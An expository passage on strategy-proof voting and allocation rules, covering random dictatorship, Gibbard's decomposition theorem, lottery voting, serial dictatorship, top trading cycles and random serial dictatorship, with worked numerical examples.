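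Two is also the most such a voter could need in a Borda count with four candidates. With m candidates, the maximum is m − 2, however many people vote. Under plurality, it is about half the electorate. Under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, it is one less than the number of voters. With 1,001 voters and four candidates, the maximum is 2 for Borda, 500 for plurality and 1,000 for instant runoff.

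Berker and colleagues prove that no anonymous rule under which every candidate can win keeps its maximum below m − 2 for electorates of every size. The Borda count is therefore the best such rule by this standard. How resistant plurality is to manipulation depends on the measure. In a large random electorate, a single voter can seldom gain by lying, but a lie that does work can be worth hundreds of honest votes.

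## Choosing the dictator by lottery

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also assumes that chance plays no part in the choice. A committee that draws lots can treat all its members equally, let any alternative win and give nobody a reason to lie. Under random dictatorship, each member fills in a ballot, the chair draws one from a hat, and the alternative ranked first on that ballot wins. A ballot affects the result only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins, so no voter can gain by ranking the alternatives dishonestly.

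Voter i becomes the dictator with a fixed probability βᵢ, which can differ between voters. An alternative's chance of winning is the sum of βᵢ over the voters who rank it first. If all voters have the same chance, an alternative that 60 of 100 voters rank first wins with probability 0.6.

### Honesty when the outcome is a lottery

A voter's ranking of the alternatives doesn't determine how she compares lotteries over them. In the earlier plurality example, Ann votes for a, Ben votes for b, and Cat prefers c to b and b to a. Suppose they break ties by lot. If Cat votes honestly, each alternative wins with probability 1/3. If she votes for b, b wins for certain. Whether she prefers that depends on how much she likes b compared with a and c.

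In the usual model, each alternative has a numerical utility for each voter, and voters want the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the probabilities. Suppose Cat's utility is 1 for c and 0 for a. If her utility for b is 0.9, her expected utility is about 0.63 when she votes honestly and 0.9 when she lies. If her utility for b is 0.3, she can expect about 0.43 from voting honestly and only 0.3 from lying.

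Gibbard uses the term "decision scheme" for a procedure that turns a profile of strict rankings into a lottery. A decision scheme is strategy-proof if an honest ballot maximises every voter's expected utility, whatever the others report, for any utilities consistent with the voter's true ranking. Plurality with random tie-breaking is not strategy-proof, because Cat gains by lying whenever her utility for b is more than 0.5.

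### The ingredients of every strategy-proof scheme

Gibbard gives three examples of strategy-proof schemes and considers all of them unattractive. One is the draw from a hat. In another, the organiser collects the ballots, draws two alternatives at random and uses the ballots to decide between them by majority vote. A lie can then change the result only in favour of the alternative the voter likes less. In the last, a coin toss decides which of these two schemes to use.

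His 1977 theorem shows that every strategy-proof scheme is a probability mixture of strategy-proof schemes that are either unilateral, meaning that only one voter's ballot counts, or duple, meaning that only two fixed alternatives can win. An organiser could run any such mixture by drawing one of its component schemes, with probabilities fixed in advance, and applying it to the ballots.

Some mixtures look quite different from drawing a ballot at random. One such mixture gives each alternative a chance of winning proportional to its Borda score. With the ballots from the earlier Borda example, the chances are as follows.

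| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice reports abcd, the truth | 3/18 | 6/18 | 7/18 | 2/18 |
| Alice reports badc | 2/18 | 7/18 | 6/18 | 3/18 |

The lie that made b win under the ordinary Borda count now hurts Alice. It moves a probability of 1/18 from a to b and another 1/18 from c to d, and she dislikes both changes. The scheme is a mixture of unilateral ones, because the organiser could get the same probabilities by drawing a voter at random and then selecting that voter's first, second or third choice with probabilities 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Gibbard mentions a similar proposal by the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which each voter puts more tickets in the drum for a first choice than for a second. The drawback is that d can win although all three voters prefer b to d, and even a unanimous favourite would win only half the time.

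Gibbard's proof starts from two conditions that together amount to strategy-proofness. The first, nonperversity, requires that moving an alternative up a ballot never makes it less likely to win. The second requires that if a voter reorders only her top two or top three alternatives among themselves, their combined probability of winning stays the same. Otherwise, a voter who valued everything in that group at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0 would gain by choosing whichever order made the group more likely to win. Plurality with ties broken at random violates the second condition. When Cat swaps c and b at the top of her ballot, their combined probability rises from 2/3 to 1.

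So if Ann swaps two neighbouring alternatives, x and y, on her ballot, she only moves probability from one to the other. The amount cannot depend on how Ben orders any other pair. Suppose Ben swaps two neighbours on his own ballot, at least one of which is neither x nor y. Then at least one of x and y, say y, keeps its place on his ballot, so his swap does not change y's probability, whether he makes it before or after Ann's. Ann's swap must therefore change y's probability by the same amount whether or not Ben makes his.

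The amount therefore depends only on Ann's own ballot and on how the others order x and y. Gibbard shows that it is the sum of two parts. The first depends on Ann's ballot alone and belongs to a unilateral scheme. The second depends on how the voters order x and y and belongs to a scheme confined to those two alternatives. Adding these parts for all the voters and all the pairs of alternatives, along with any probabilities that no ballot can affect, gives the original scheme.

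Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the result to procedures in which people choose among finitely many strategies of any kind. If everyone always has a dominant strategy and uses it, the procedure is again a mixture of unilateral and duple ones.

Both ingredients can be useful on their own. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (2025) applies them to a group that must select one of its members, ideally a needy one, although members favour their friends. If each member is independently needy with probability q, the probability that a random dictator with f friends has at least one needy friend to select is 1 − (1 − q)ᶠ. With three friends and q = 0.2, this is about 0.49, whereas selecting a member at random would pick a needy one with probability 0.2.

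### Efficiency after the draw and before it

If there are at least three alternatives and a strategy-proof scheme never selects an alternative when everyone prefers some other one, the scheme must be a mixture of dictatorships. Gibbard credits this consequence to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. The mixture cannot contain a scheme confined to two alternatives, x and y, because that scheme would select one of them even if everyone preferred z to both. A unilateral scheme in the mixture must always select its ruler's favourite. If it sometimes selected y although its ruler preferred x, it would still sometimes select y when everyone else preferred x too, because it ignores their ballots.

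Unanimity, which requires only that an alternative wins for certain if every voter ranks it first, leads to the same conclusion. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends this result to schemes that use lotteries over sets of alternatives. If the scheme must also be anonymous, the only strategy-proof option left is to give every voter the same chance of being dictator, as Lederer (2025) points out in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*.

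After the draw, no other outcome would be preferred by everyone, because the dictator has got his or her favourite. Before the draw, however, everyone may prefer a different lottery. Suppose Ann ranks the options a, c, b from best to worst, Ben ranks them b, c, a, and each has an equal chance of being dictator.

| | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| a for certain | 1 | 0 |
| b for certain | 0 | 1 |
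| c for certain | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Drawing the dictator | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both would much rather have c for certain than face the draw, yet c cannot win because neither ranks it first. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) describes a larger example, in which 1,000 voters each have a different favourite but all rank the same further alternative second. Random dictatorship gives that alternative zero probability.

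Giving voters unequal chances does not solve the problem. If Ann decides with probability 0.99, the draw is worth 0.99 to her and 0.01 to Ben. If c is worth 0.995 to her and 0.02 to him, both still prefer getting c for certain. Gibbard uses this construction to prove that, with at least three alternatives, a strategy-proof scheme always produces lotteries that are efficient before the draw only if one voter is certain to be the dictator. A fixed dictator already gets his or her favourite for certain, so no other lottery could make everyone better off.

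Efficiency before the draw therefore restores the inequality that the lottery was meant to remove. How much this matters depends on how often good compromises exist. If c were worth only 0.1 to Ann and Ben, both would prefer the draw, but their ballots would be the same, so a scheme that uses only rankings must treat the two cases alike.

### Asking voters how much they care

An obvious remedy is to ask voters for utilities as well as rankings. Suppose that if Ann and Ben name different favourites and both value the remaining alternative above 0.5, that alternative wins. Otherwise, they choose the dictator by lottery. If they report honestly in the example, they get c.

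But suppose that Ann's true favourite is c, that she values a at 0.9 and b at 0, and that Ben's utilities are as before. If she is honest, the only possible compromise is a, which Ben detests, so they draw between c and b and her expected utility is 0.5. If she pretends that a is her favourite and that c is worth 0.9, c becomes the compromise and wins for certain, so lying raises her expected utility from 0.5 to 1.

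In an unpublished 1980 paper, Aanund Hylland proved that every remedy of this kind fails. If there are at least three alternatives and voters may report any utilities, a unanimous, strategy-proof scheme must still be a random dictatorship, which ignores everything in the reports except the voters' favourites.

Dutta and colleagues give a simpler proof that relies on voters who are almost indifferent between two alternatives. Suppose a is Ann's favourite, while Ben values b at 1, a at 0.99 and c at 0. Ben could guarantee himself 0.99 by naming a as his favourite, since a would then win for certain. An honest report must give him at least as much, so c's probability cannot exceed 0.01. As the gap between Ben's values for b and a shrinks, this limit falls towards zero. The proof then uses similar voters to show that the probabilities of a and b must approach a fixed split, and that a compromise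 must have zero probability at every other profile too. In an erratum, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) repaired one of these steps after John Hegeman pointed out that it exchanged two limits without justification.

The theorem requires that a voter's utilities for different alternatives can be arbitrarily close. Dutta and colleagues also consider voters whose utilities for any two alternatives are either equal or at least η apart. For two voters and three alternatives, they construct a strategy-proof scheme that gives a compromise a probability of up to η/(1 + η) if both voters value it at 0.5 or more. If η is 0.25, the compromise wins with probability 0.2 and each voter's favourite with probability 0.4. If both voters value the compromise at 0.75, this raises each voter's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.55, compared with 0.75 if the compromise were certain to win. The improvement disappears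 as η approaches zero.

### Voters who like several alternatives equally

A separate problem arises when the dictator has several favourites. If a fixed list of alternatives breaks the tie, the result may be inefficient, because the list might select a when the dictator is indifferent between a and b and everyone else prefers b. A natural alternative is to draw a complete order of voters. The first voter keeps only their favourites, the second keeps their own favourites among those, and so on until one alternative is left.

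This procedure is strategy-proof, but its lottery can be worse for everyone than another one. In the table, brackets mark ties.

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ann | (a c) b d |
| Ben | (b d) a c |
| Cat | a d b c |
| Dora | b c a d |

If Ann comes first and Dora second, for example, Ann keeps a and c, and Dora chooses c. Over all possible orders, a and b each win with probability 5/12, and c and d each win with probability 1/12. All four voters would prefer to toss a coin between a and b, whatever their exact utilities. Compared with the draw, the coin toss moves the 1/12 on c and the 1/12 on d to a and b. Cat, for instance, can regard this as replacing d with a and c with b, and she likes both changes.

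*The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to ballots with ties is both strategy-proof and efficient in this sense, even under a much weaker standard of strategy-proofness.

### Compromises that require guesswork

Voters can reach some compromises if the mechanism need not give each of them a strategy that is best whatever the others do. *Robust Mechanism Design and Dominant Strategy Voting Rules* (Börgers and Smith, 2011) studies a procedure in which each of two voters names a favourite and lists every alternative he or she would accept. If the lists overlap, an alternative on both lists wins for certain. Otherwise, a draw decides between their favourites. Ann and Ben can both list c and get 0.9 each.

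Ben, however, has to guess what Ann wants. Suppose each is equally likely to be the dictator, and Ben expects Ann to list c whatever her favourite is. If her favourite is a, he should accept c, since it gives him 0.9 and the draw would give him 0.5. If her favourite is c, he should refuse, because the draw between b and c would give him 0.95. He should therefore accept only if he thinks there is more than a 1/9 chance that her favourite is a.

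Börgers and Smith prove that, whatever the two voters believe about each other, this procedure has an equilibrium in which neither expects to do worse than under random dictatorship, and in some situations both expect to do better. A voter who dislikes compromise can list only his or her favourite. But expectations can be wrong. If Ben accepts c and Ann's favourite turns out to be c, he gets 0.05 less than the draw would have given him. When Börgers and Smith use the voters' actual preferences instead of their expectations, they find that any procedure that sometimes yields more total utility than random dictatorship also sometimes yields less.

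*Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) describes a version for larger groups. Everyone submits a consensus ballot and a fall-back ballot. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, a randomly drawn fall-back ballot decides. If all voters prefer a particular option to the draw, each has good reason to name it, provided they expect everyone else to do so. A single dissenter among 1,000 voters is enough to trigger the draw. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2025) proposes methods intended to give minorities an equal share of effective power even if voters act strategically. These methods rely less on chance, and one of them is based on automatic bargaining over lotteries.

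### A reason for every voter to be honest

With three voters and three alternatives, only 864 of the 3,240 possible misreports harm the liar if Dora always decides. If each voter decides with probability 1/3, the number rises to 2,592, because any voter might now be the one who decides. The other 648 only swap a voter's second and third choices, which doesn't affect the outcome.

Naming one's favourite is strictly best, but the penalty for lying is small in a large group. If a voter values their favourite at 1 and the alternative on the false ballot at 0.5, lying lowers their expected utility by 0.5/n with n voters, or one two-millionth in an electorate of a million.

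An organiser who also wants voters to rank their lower choices honestly could draw a voter and two alternatives at random, and select whichever of the two that voter ranks higher. Every false ranking reverses at least one pair, so a voter who lies risks getting the alternative they like less. This procedure is equivalent to choosing each alternative with probability proportional to its Borda score, so it too can fail to select a unanimous favourite. To make such failures rarer, the organiser could use it with a probability of 1% and otherwise draw a dictator.

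The same idea can strengthen incentives under rules that do not normally use a dictator. Suppose a committee of 101 decides between two options by majority vote, and everyone knows that 80 members support the first. No single vote can change the result, so members lose nothing by voting carelessly or falsely. If there is instead a 1% chance that a randomly chosen member's vote decides the outcome, each member has about one chance in 10,000 of being decisive, and the majority loses with a probability of only about 0.2%.

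With three or more alternatives, the main rule may reward lying, and a small chance of becoming dictator will not usually outweigh a large gain from a lie. It can if the main rule hardly responds to any single report. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) compares two ways of penalising lies when people also act individually on the group's choice. For example, residents might report their addresses to a city deciding where to put two libraries, and later use one of them. Under what the paper calls the commitment mechanism, the city would choose the sites at random, without looking at the reports, and then make each resident use the library nearer to the address they gave, so a false address could only make the journey longer.

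Let γ be the loss that any lie causes the liar under at least one possible choice of sites. The paper's guaranteed penalty for lying is γ/n with a random dictator, where n is the number of residents, but at least γ divided by the number of possible choices with the commitment mechanism. With 10,000 residents and five possible choices, these are γ/10,000 and γ/5. The second penalty does not shrink as the population grows, but it is available only when the organiser can restrict what people do afterwards, which is not possible in an election for a single office.

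Voters also need an incentive to learn their own preferences. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) considers a committee that votes on a proposal whose value to each member is unknown until that member makes the effort to study it. Before voting, members predict the result, and the organiser pays them based on their accuracy. The majority then decides with high probability, and otherwise a randomly chosen member decides.

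The small chance of dictatorship ensures that every vote can matter, but it gives members hardly any reason to study the proposal. Suppose the proposal is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to a member. If that member decided alone, studying it would raise the member's expected payoff from 0 to 0.5, because the member could reject a bad proposal. With 101 members and a 0.01 chance of random dictatorship, the chance of being dictator adds only about 0.00005 to the value of studying.

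The payments for predictions provide the main incentive. If what a member would learn about their own interests is related to how others will vote, learning it improves their prediction. If it is unrelated, they can vote on their present judgement without worrying about what a close vote would reveal. Camara and colleagues show that, as the committee grows, the best equilibria select the option with the greatest total value, and even the worst do as well as choosing on the information available at the start. These guarantees require an organiser who can make the payments as large as necessary.

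### Electing representatives by lottery

In *Lottery Voting* (1995), the legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar proposes electing legislatures by random ballot, with each district drawing one ballot from a drum to choose its representative. Every ballot has the same chance of deciding, so a candidate with 20% of the votes has a 20% chance of winning. Supporters of small parties have no reason to vote for a stronger candidate whom they like less.

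Across many districts, most of the luck averages out. Suppose a party has 20% of the vote in each of 400 districts. It might win no seats under plurality voting, but it would win 80 on average under a lottery, and usually between 64 and 96. Redrawing the boundaries between districts of equal size would not change this average, which depends only on the party's total vote.

Amar (1984) presented the idea as a response to the exclusion of persistent minorities, but thought it workable only for choosing representatives, who would then decide policy. In a single decision, luck cannot average out. If 80% of citizens support a treaty, a random draw would reject it one time in five. Even for a legislature, the guarantee of honesty assumes that voters care only about who represents their own district. A voter who wants a balanced parliament might prefer a different local candidate depending on who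 wins elsewhere.

Gibbard considered the draw from a hat in his 1973 article and objected that it leaves too much to chance. In 1977 he called every mixture of unilateral and duple schemes "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions. With the draw from a hat, if 99 of 100 voters put a first and z last, and the remaining voter puts z first, z still has a 1% chance of winning. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad z is and whether the group can reverse the decision.

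Strategy-proofness conflicts with reducing the role of chance. Barberà proved in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* (1977) that a scheme that limits chance in this way and satisfies a unanimity condition is either manipulable or dictatorial. Lederer investigates which voters would have to be honest for a more decisive scheme to work. In one of his schemes, an alternative wins for certain if all but k voters rank it first, and otherwise a randomly chosen voter decides.

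Suppose there are 100 voters and k is 10, so an alternative with 90 first places wins for certain. If 89 voters put a first, ten put z first, and Ann prefers c to a and a to z, she can make a certain to win by putting it first. This removes a 10% chance of getting z but gives up a 1% chance of getting c. She will be honest only if she prefers c to a at least ten times as strongly as she prefers a to z. The scheme suits voters who care mainly about getting their favourite. Lederer also proves that if some voters may be almost indifferent between their top two choices, no efficient scheme that keeps them honest can guarantee an alternative a chance of winning much higher than its share of the first places.

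The group does not need a lottery if some alternative is sure to beat every other one in a head-to-head majority vote. The group can select that alternative, called the Condorcet winner. A voter who prefers y to the winner x already supports y against x, so no lie can help y beat x. In *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023) study the set of preference profiles that have a Condorcet winner. They show that with an odd number of voters, this set can be enlarged only slightly before random dictatorships become the only strategy-proof schemes under which every alternative can win.

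## Letting people choose in turn: serial dictatorship

If a dictator has several equal favourites, another person, the "prime henchman", can choose among them. The rule stays strategy-proof if a fixed list settles any ties that remain. Gibbard used this case to show why his 1977 theorem covers only strict rankings.

The henchman's rule is not a mixture of unilateral schemes and schemes confined to two alternatives. It can't contain a scheme confined to x and y, because neither wins when z is the dictator's only favourite. It also can't contain a unilateral scheme ruled by anyone else, because that would sometimes deny the dictator a favourite. That leaves only a unilateral scheme that uses the dictator's ballot alone, but the henchman's ballot matters whenever the dictator has a tie.

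Such ties are unavoidable when a group divides objects among its members. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat are dividing three bedrooms, and Ann cares only about her own. Two assignments give her room a, and she is indifferent between them, so Ben can choose next without making her worse off. Under a serial dictatorship, people choose in a fixed order, each from the options that earlier people have left open.

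### Three people and three rooms

In an example from *Random Assignment* (Chen and de Raaij, 2026), two people rank the rooms abc and the third ranks them bca. Suppose the first two are Ann and Ben, the third is Cat, and they choose in that order. A person's menu is now the set of rooms he or she can obtain.

| Person | Ranking | Menu | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | abc | a, b, c | a |
| Ben | abc | b, c | b |
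| Cat | bca | c | c |

Ann's menu always contains every room. Ben's depends on Ann's report, and Cat's depends on Ann's and Ben's. No one's report affects their own menu, and reporting honestly gets them the room they like best on that menu, so the rule is strategy-proof. For example, if Ben pretended to like c best, he would get c instead of b.

The result is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no other assignment could help one person without hurting another. Suppose another assignment were at least as good for everyone. Ann has her favourite room, so she must keep it. Ben has his favourite among the rooms Ann left, so he must keep his too. The same argument applies to each later person in the order, who already has the best of the rooms left by those before them. Nobody's room can change, so the two assignments must be the same.

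The order makes a large difference to what people get. If Cat chose first, then Ben, then Ann, Cat would get b, Ben a and Ann c. Cho (2016), in *Indivisible Goods Allocation*, proves a result of Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez that every efficient assignment arises from some order. Given an efficient assignment, the order has to place one person before another whenever the second would rather have the first's room. These requirements can't form a cycle, because the people in it could then all do better by passing their rooms along it, and the assignment wouldn't be efficient. So some order satisfies them all. In that order, every room a person prefers to the assigned one is taken before his or her turn, so each person chooses the assigned room.

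### Shared outcomes and separate ones

When everyone must share one outcome, taking turns makes no difference if the first person to choose has a strict ranking. If Ann has such a ranking and chooses a site for the group's bridge, Ben can only choose the same site, so serial dictatorship is the same as plain dictatorship. Root and Ahn treat voting as an allocation problem in which everyone must receive the same object. This is almost the opposite of the room problem, in which no two people may receive the same room.

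They describe every strategy-proof, efficient rule for two people under any such constraint, provided that each person may have any strict ranking and cares only about what he or she receives. Both people get their favourites if the constraint allows it. If the favourites clash, the rule makes one person the local dictator for that clash. The local dictator gets his or her favourite, and the other person gets the object he or she likes best among those compatible with it. Two clashes must have the same local dictator if either person's favourite is the same in both.

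This last requirement explains why voting leads to dictatorship but room allocation need not. Let (a, b) be the clash in which Ann wants a and Ben wants b. With three alternatives and one shared outcome, (a, b) and (a, c) must have the same local dictator because Ann wants a in both. Likewise, (a, c) and (b, c) must have the same local dictator because Ben wants c in both. Repeating this argument connects all six clashes, so the same person prevails in every one.

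With two alternatives, Ann and Ben disagree only at (a, b), where Ann prefers a and Ben prefers b, and at (b, a), where their preferences are reversed. If Ann gets her way in the first case and Ben in the second, a wins unless both prefer b. Two partners follow this rule when a is the status quo and either can veto a change.

When Ann and Ben are choosing separate rooms from a, b and c, they clash only if they want the same one. No two of the possible clashes, (a, a), (b, b) and (c, c), involve the same room, so each room can have its own local dictator. Ann might have first claim on a and b, and Ben on c. If one person has first claim on every room, the rule is a serial dictatorship.

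### Conditions that force a fixed order

A landlord who always gives Ann room a, Ben room b and Cat room c, whatever they want, also gives them no reason to lie. So a rule can be strategy-proof without letting people choose in turn. Svensson (1999), in *Strategy-proof allocation of indivisible goods*, proved that serial dictatorships are the only rules that are strategy-proof, neutral and non-bossy.

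An allocation rule is neutral if renaming the objects in everyone's ranking only renames them in the result. It is non-bossy if nobody can change what others receive without also changing what they receive themselves. Cho proves a version of the theorem in which there are as many people as objects, everyone receives exactly one, and people may have any strict ranking. Nobody owns anything at the start, and the rule uses neither money nor chance. The theorem does not assume efficiency, which follows from the other conditions.

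To see why it holds for three people, take a rule that meets the conditions and suppose everyone reports abc. Let Ann be the person who gets a, Ben the one who gets b and Cat the one who gets c. Now take any other profile and work out what they would choose if Ann went first, Ben second and Cat third. By neutrality, we can rename the rooms so that Ann would choose a, Ben b and Cat c. We have to show that the rule gives them these rooms.

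We replace the three reports of abc with the new rankings, one at a time. Ann's new ranking puts a first, and she could get a by reporting abc, so she must still get it. Her room has not changed, so by non-bossiness nobody else's has either. Ben's new ranking puts b above c, and he could get b by reporting abc, so he must get a or b. If his new report got him a, he would gain by submitting it when his true ranking was abc. He therefore keeps b, and by non-bossiness the others keep their rooms. If Cat's new report got her a or b, she would also gain by submitting it when her true ranking was abc, so she keeps c.

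Each of the three conditions excludes some rules. Without strategy-proofness, a rule could give each person in turn the remaining room they rank last. Without non-bossiness, a rule could give Ann her favourite room, Ben the room Ann ranks second and Cat the room Ann ranks third. Nobody can gain by lying under this second rule, but Ann can make Ben and Cat swap rooms by reversing her second and third choices, without changing her own room. The rule is a version of an example in *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency* (Babaioff and Manaker Morag, 2024).

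In Cho's example of a rule that is not neutral, Ann chooses first if room a is her favourite. Otherwise Ben chooses first and Ann second. If a is not Ann's favourite, she could choose first by pretending that it is, but she would then get a. An honest report gets her at least her second choice, which can't be worse than a.

Non-bossiness is the hardest condition to defend as a principle in itself. Its main attraction is that it prevents collusion. *Justified Fairness in House Allocation Problems* (Coreno and Feng, 2024) explains that a strategy-proof rule for assigning rooms is non-bossy exactly when no group can misreport so that one member gains and none loses. Under the bossy rule above, Ann could help Ben without making herself worse off, and he might pay her to do it.

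Coreno and Feng also derive serial dictatorship without assuming neutrality, non-bossiness or efficiency. They require that if Ann and Ben report identical rankings, the same one of them always does better, whatever anyone else reports. Only serial dictatorships satisfy both this condition and strategy-proofness. If which of them does better may depend on what others report, but the rule must also resist manipulation by groups, it has to be a sequential dictatorship. The first chooser is then fixed, but earlier choices can determine who chooses next. For example, Ben might choose second if Ann takes a, and Cat might if Ann takes anything else.

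### Several objects each

Students choosing courses, or heirs dividing furniture, may each receive several objects. They can choose in a fixed order, with a fixed quota for each person. Babaioff and Manaker Morag prove that these serial-quota rules are the only strategy-proof, neutral and non-bossy ones, even among rules that may leave some objects unallocated. The result requires that people have strict preferences over bundles and that extra objects never make a bundle worse. The set of possible preferences must not depend on the objects' names, and it must include every lexicographic preference, under which one better object outweighs any number of lesser ones.

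Each person has to take their whole quota in a single turn. Suppose instead that Ann takes one object, Ben takes one and Ann takes the last. Ann's ranking is abc and Ben's is bca. If Ann starts with a, Ben takes b and she ends up with a and c. If she starts with b, Ben takes c and she ends up with a and b. Ann does better by postponing her favourite because her first pick affects what is left for her second.

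Serial-quota rules are often inefficient. In an example from Babaioff and Manaker Morag, Ann picks one of three objects and Ben gets the other two. Ann values the objects at 11, 10 and 10, and Ben values them at 10, 1 and 1. Ann takes the first object, which leaves Ben with a pair worth 2 to him. If they swapped, Ann would have 20 and Ben 10. A serial-quota rule is efficient only if it hands out every object and gives everyone after the first person a quota of zero or one.

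Root and Ahn prove that when people may receive up to k objects, with k at least two, and may have any strict preferences over bundles, only sequential dictatorships are both efficient and resistant to manipulation by groups. *Coalitional strategy-proof and resource-monotonic solutions for multiple assignment problems* (2003) establishes a similar result and shows that adding a condition on how the rule responds when more objects become available leaves only serial dictatorships. Root and Ahn also show that only sequential dictatorships meet both of their conditions when an even number of students must pair up as roommates.

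### Trading instead of taking turns

Neutrality is inappropriate if people already live in the rooms. Suppose Ann lives in c, Ben in b and Cat in a, and each may refuse to move to a room they like less. Top trading cycles, a procedure devised by the mathematician David Gale, lets them exchange rooms without choosing in a fixed order.

Everyone points to the owner of their favourite room, possibly themselves. Because there are finitely many people, at least one cycle must form. The people in each cycle take the rooms of the people they point to and leave. Those who remain then point to the owners of their favourite remaining rooms, and so on until everyone has a room.

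With the earlier rankings, Ann and Ben both point to Cat, who owns a, while Cat points to Ben, who owns b. Ben and Cat exchange rooms and leave, and Ann keeps c. Cat's first choice determines who gets a. If she had liked c best, she would have exchanged rooms with Ann instead, and Ben would have kept b.

Ann can't gain by lying, because neither Ben nor Cat needs her room for their exchange. More generally, people can't change the exchanges that take place before they leave, and by reporting honestly they get the best room still available when they do. The result is efficient for the same reason as under serial dictatorship. People in the first cycles get their favourite rooms, and those in later cycles get the best of the remaining rooms.

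If there are as many objects as people, each person owns one object and all strict rankings are possible, this is the only strategy-proof, efficient rule that never leaves anyone worse off than keeping what they own. Cho attributes the result to Jinpeng Ma (1994), and Svensson's article also contains it.

Ownership can also be just a device for running the procedure. *Strategyproof Assignment by Hierarchical Exchange* (Pápai 2000) identifies rules in which one person can control several objects, although nobody has real property rights. When someone leaves with one object, others inherit control of the rest according to fixed instructions. Ann, Ben and Cat choose in turn if Ann controls everything at first, Ben inherits whatever she leaves, and Cat inherits what remains after him. If each of them starts with control of one object instead, they are using top trading cycles.

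Pápai assumes that each person receives at most one object and that no money changes hands. Under those assumptions, these rules are the only efficient ones that are reallocation-proof and keep any group from gaining by misreporting together. Reallocation-proof means roughly that two people can't gain by misreporting and then swapping what they receive.

Marek Pycia and Utku Ünver dropped this last condition in 2017 and found further rules, in which a person may be the broker of a room. *Random Serial Dictatorship* (Bade 2018) describes how these rules work. A broker can trade the room but can't claim it while others own rooms the broker could get in exchange. Suppose Ann is the broker of room a, Ben owns b and Cat owns c. Ann likes a best but has to point to b, which she prefers to c. Ben points to a, so Ann gets b and Ben gets a. There is at most one broker until only three rooms remain.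 Then three people may each be the broker of one room, and a procedure called a braid is designed to avoid giving any of them the room they broker.

According to Bade, trading with owners, brokers and braids covers every efficient, strategy-proof, non-bossy rule when people rank rooms strictly and prefer any room to none. This holds even if the numbers of people and rooms differ. So these conditions permit many rules besides serial dictatorship when each person needs only one object. Root and Ahn point out that nobody has yet described all the efficient, strategy-proof rules for three or more people when non-bossiness is not required.

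### Drawing the order by lot

None of these deterministic rules can treat people equally, because two people with the same ranking can't both have the same room. Random serial dictatorship, also called random priority, picks the order at random, with every order equally likely. In the example, Ann and Ben each get room a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/6 and c with probability 1/3. Cat gets b with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3. Reporting your true ranking is best under every order, so you don't need to know the result of the draw to decide what to report.

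One could instead give out the three rooms at random and let people trade through top trading cycles. The table shows how many of the six equally likely draws lead to each assignment under the two procedures.

| Ann, Ben, Cat receive | Draws of the choosing order | Draws of the initial owners |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | 1 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 2 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 2 |

Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, and independently Donald Knuth, proved in the 1990s that the two columns always agree. Bade extended this to every efficient, strategy-proof, non-bossy rule. If the organiser assigns the roles in any such rule by a uniform lottery, each assignment of rooms has the same probability as under random serial dictatorship. As above, her theorem assumes that rankings are strict and that everyone prefers any room to none, and it allows the numbers of people and rooms to differ.

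The proof turns one rule into another in small steps that don't change the probabilities. Suppose Ann owns a, Ben owns b and Cat owns c. Ann and Ben both like c best, and Cat likes b best. Ben and Cat exchange rooms, and Ann keeps a. Now change the rule so that the person in Ann's role owns both a and b, and the person in Ben's role inherits whichever is left. Ann would then trade b for c, and Ben would get a. But if Ann and Ben also exchanged roles, Ben would trade b for c and Ann would inherit a, the same outcome as under the original rule.

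Whenever the change in ownership alters the result, swapping the two roles restores it. The lottery makes both allocations of roles equally likely, so each final assignment remains as likely as before. Bade repeats the step until one person owns everything and the next inherits whatever is left, which makes the rule a serial dictatorship. She uses separate arguments for brokers and braids.

An organiser who wants equal treatment therefore gains nothing by randomising the roles in a more elaborate rule of this kind. Differences can remain if the roles reflect real claims, such as a school's priority for children who live nearby. Even then, Che and Tercieux (2026) find in *Top Trading Cycles in Large Markets* that the advantage top trading cycles gives to people with high priority vanishes as the market grows, under a standard model with random preferences and priorities.

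### What singles out the random order

Bade's theorem concerns lotteries over the roles in a single deterministic rule. Economists long wondered whether some other fair lottery could be as good as random serial dictatorship. In 2001 Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proved that for three people and three objects, random serial dictatorship is the only strategy-proof rule that always produces efficient assignments and gives people with identical rankings identical chances.

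The conjecture that this holds for any number is false. *On constrained efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment* (2025) presents other rules that meet the same conditions. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, settled every case with at least two people and two objects in which everyone prefers any object to none. Only random serial dictatorship meets the three conditions if there are at most three people, whatever the number of objects, or if there are exactly four people and four objects. In all remaining cases, other rules also meet them.

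Pycia and Troyan (2024), in *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair*, restored uniqueness by requiring obvious strategy-proofness, which is stronger than strategy-proofness. A procedure is obviously strategy-proof if, at every decision, the worst result of following the truthful plan is at least as good as the best result of departing from it. Choosing in turn meets this condition because you are certain to get your favourite available room if you pick it.

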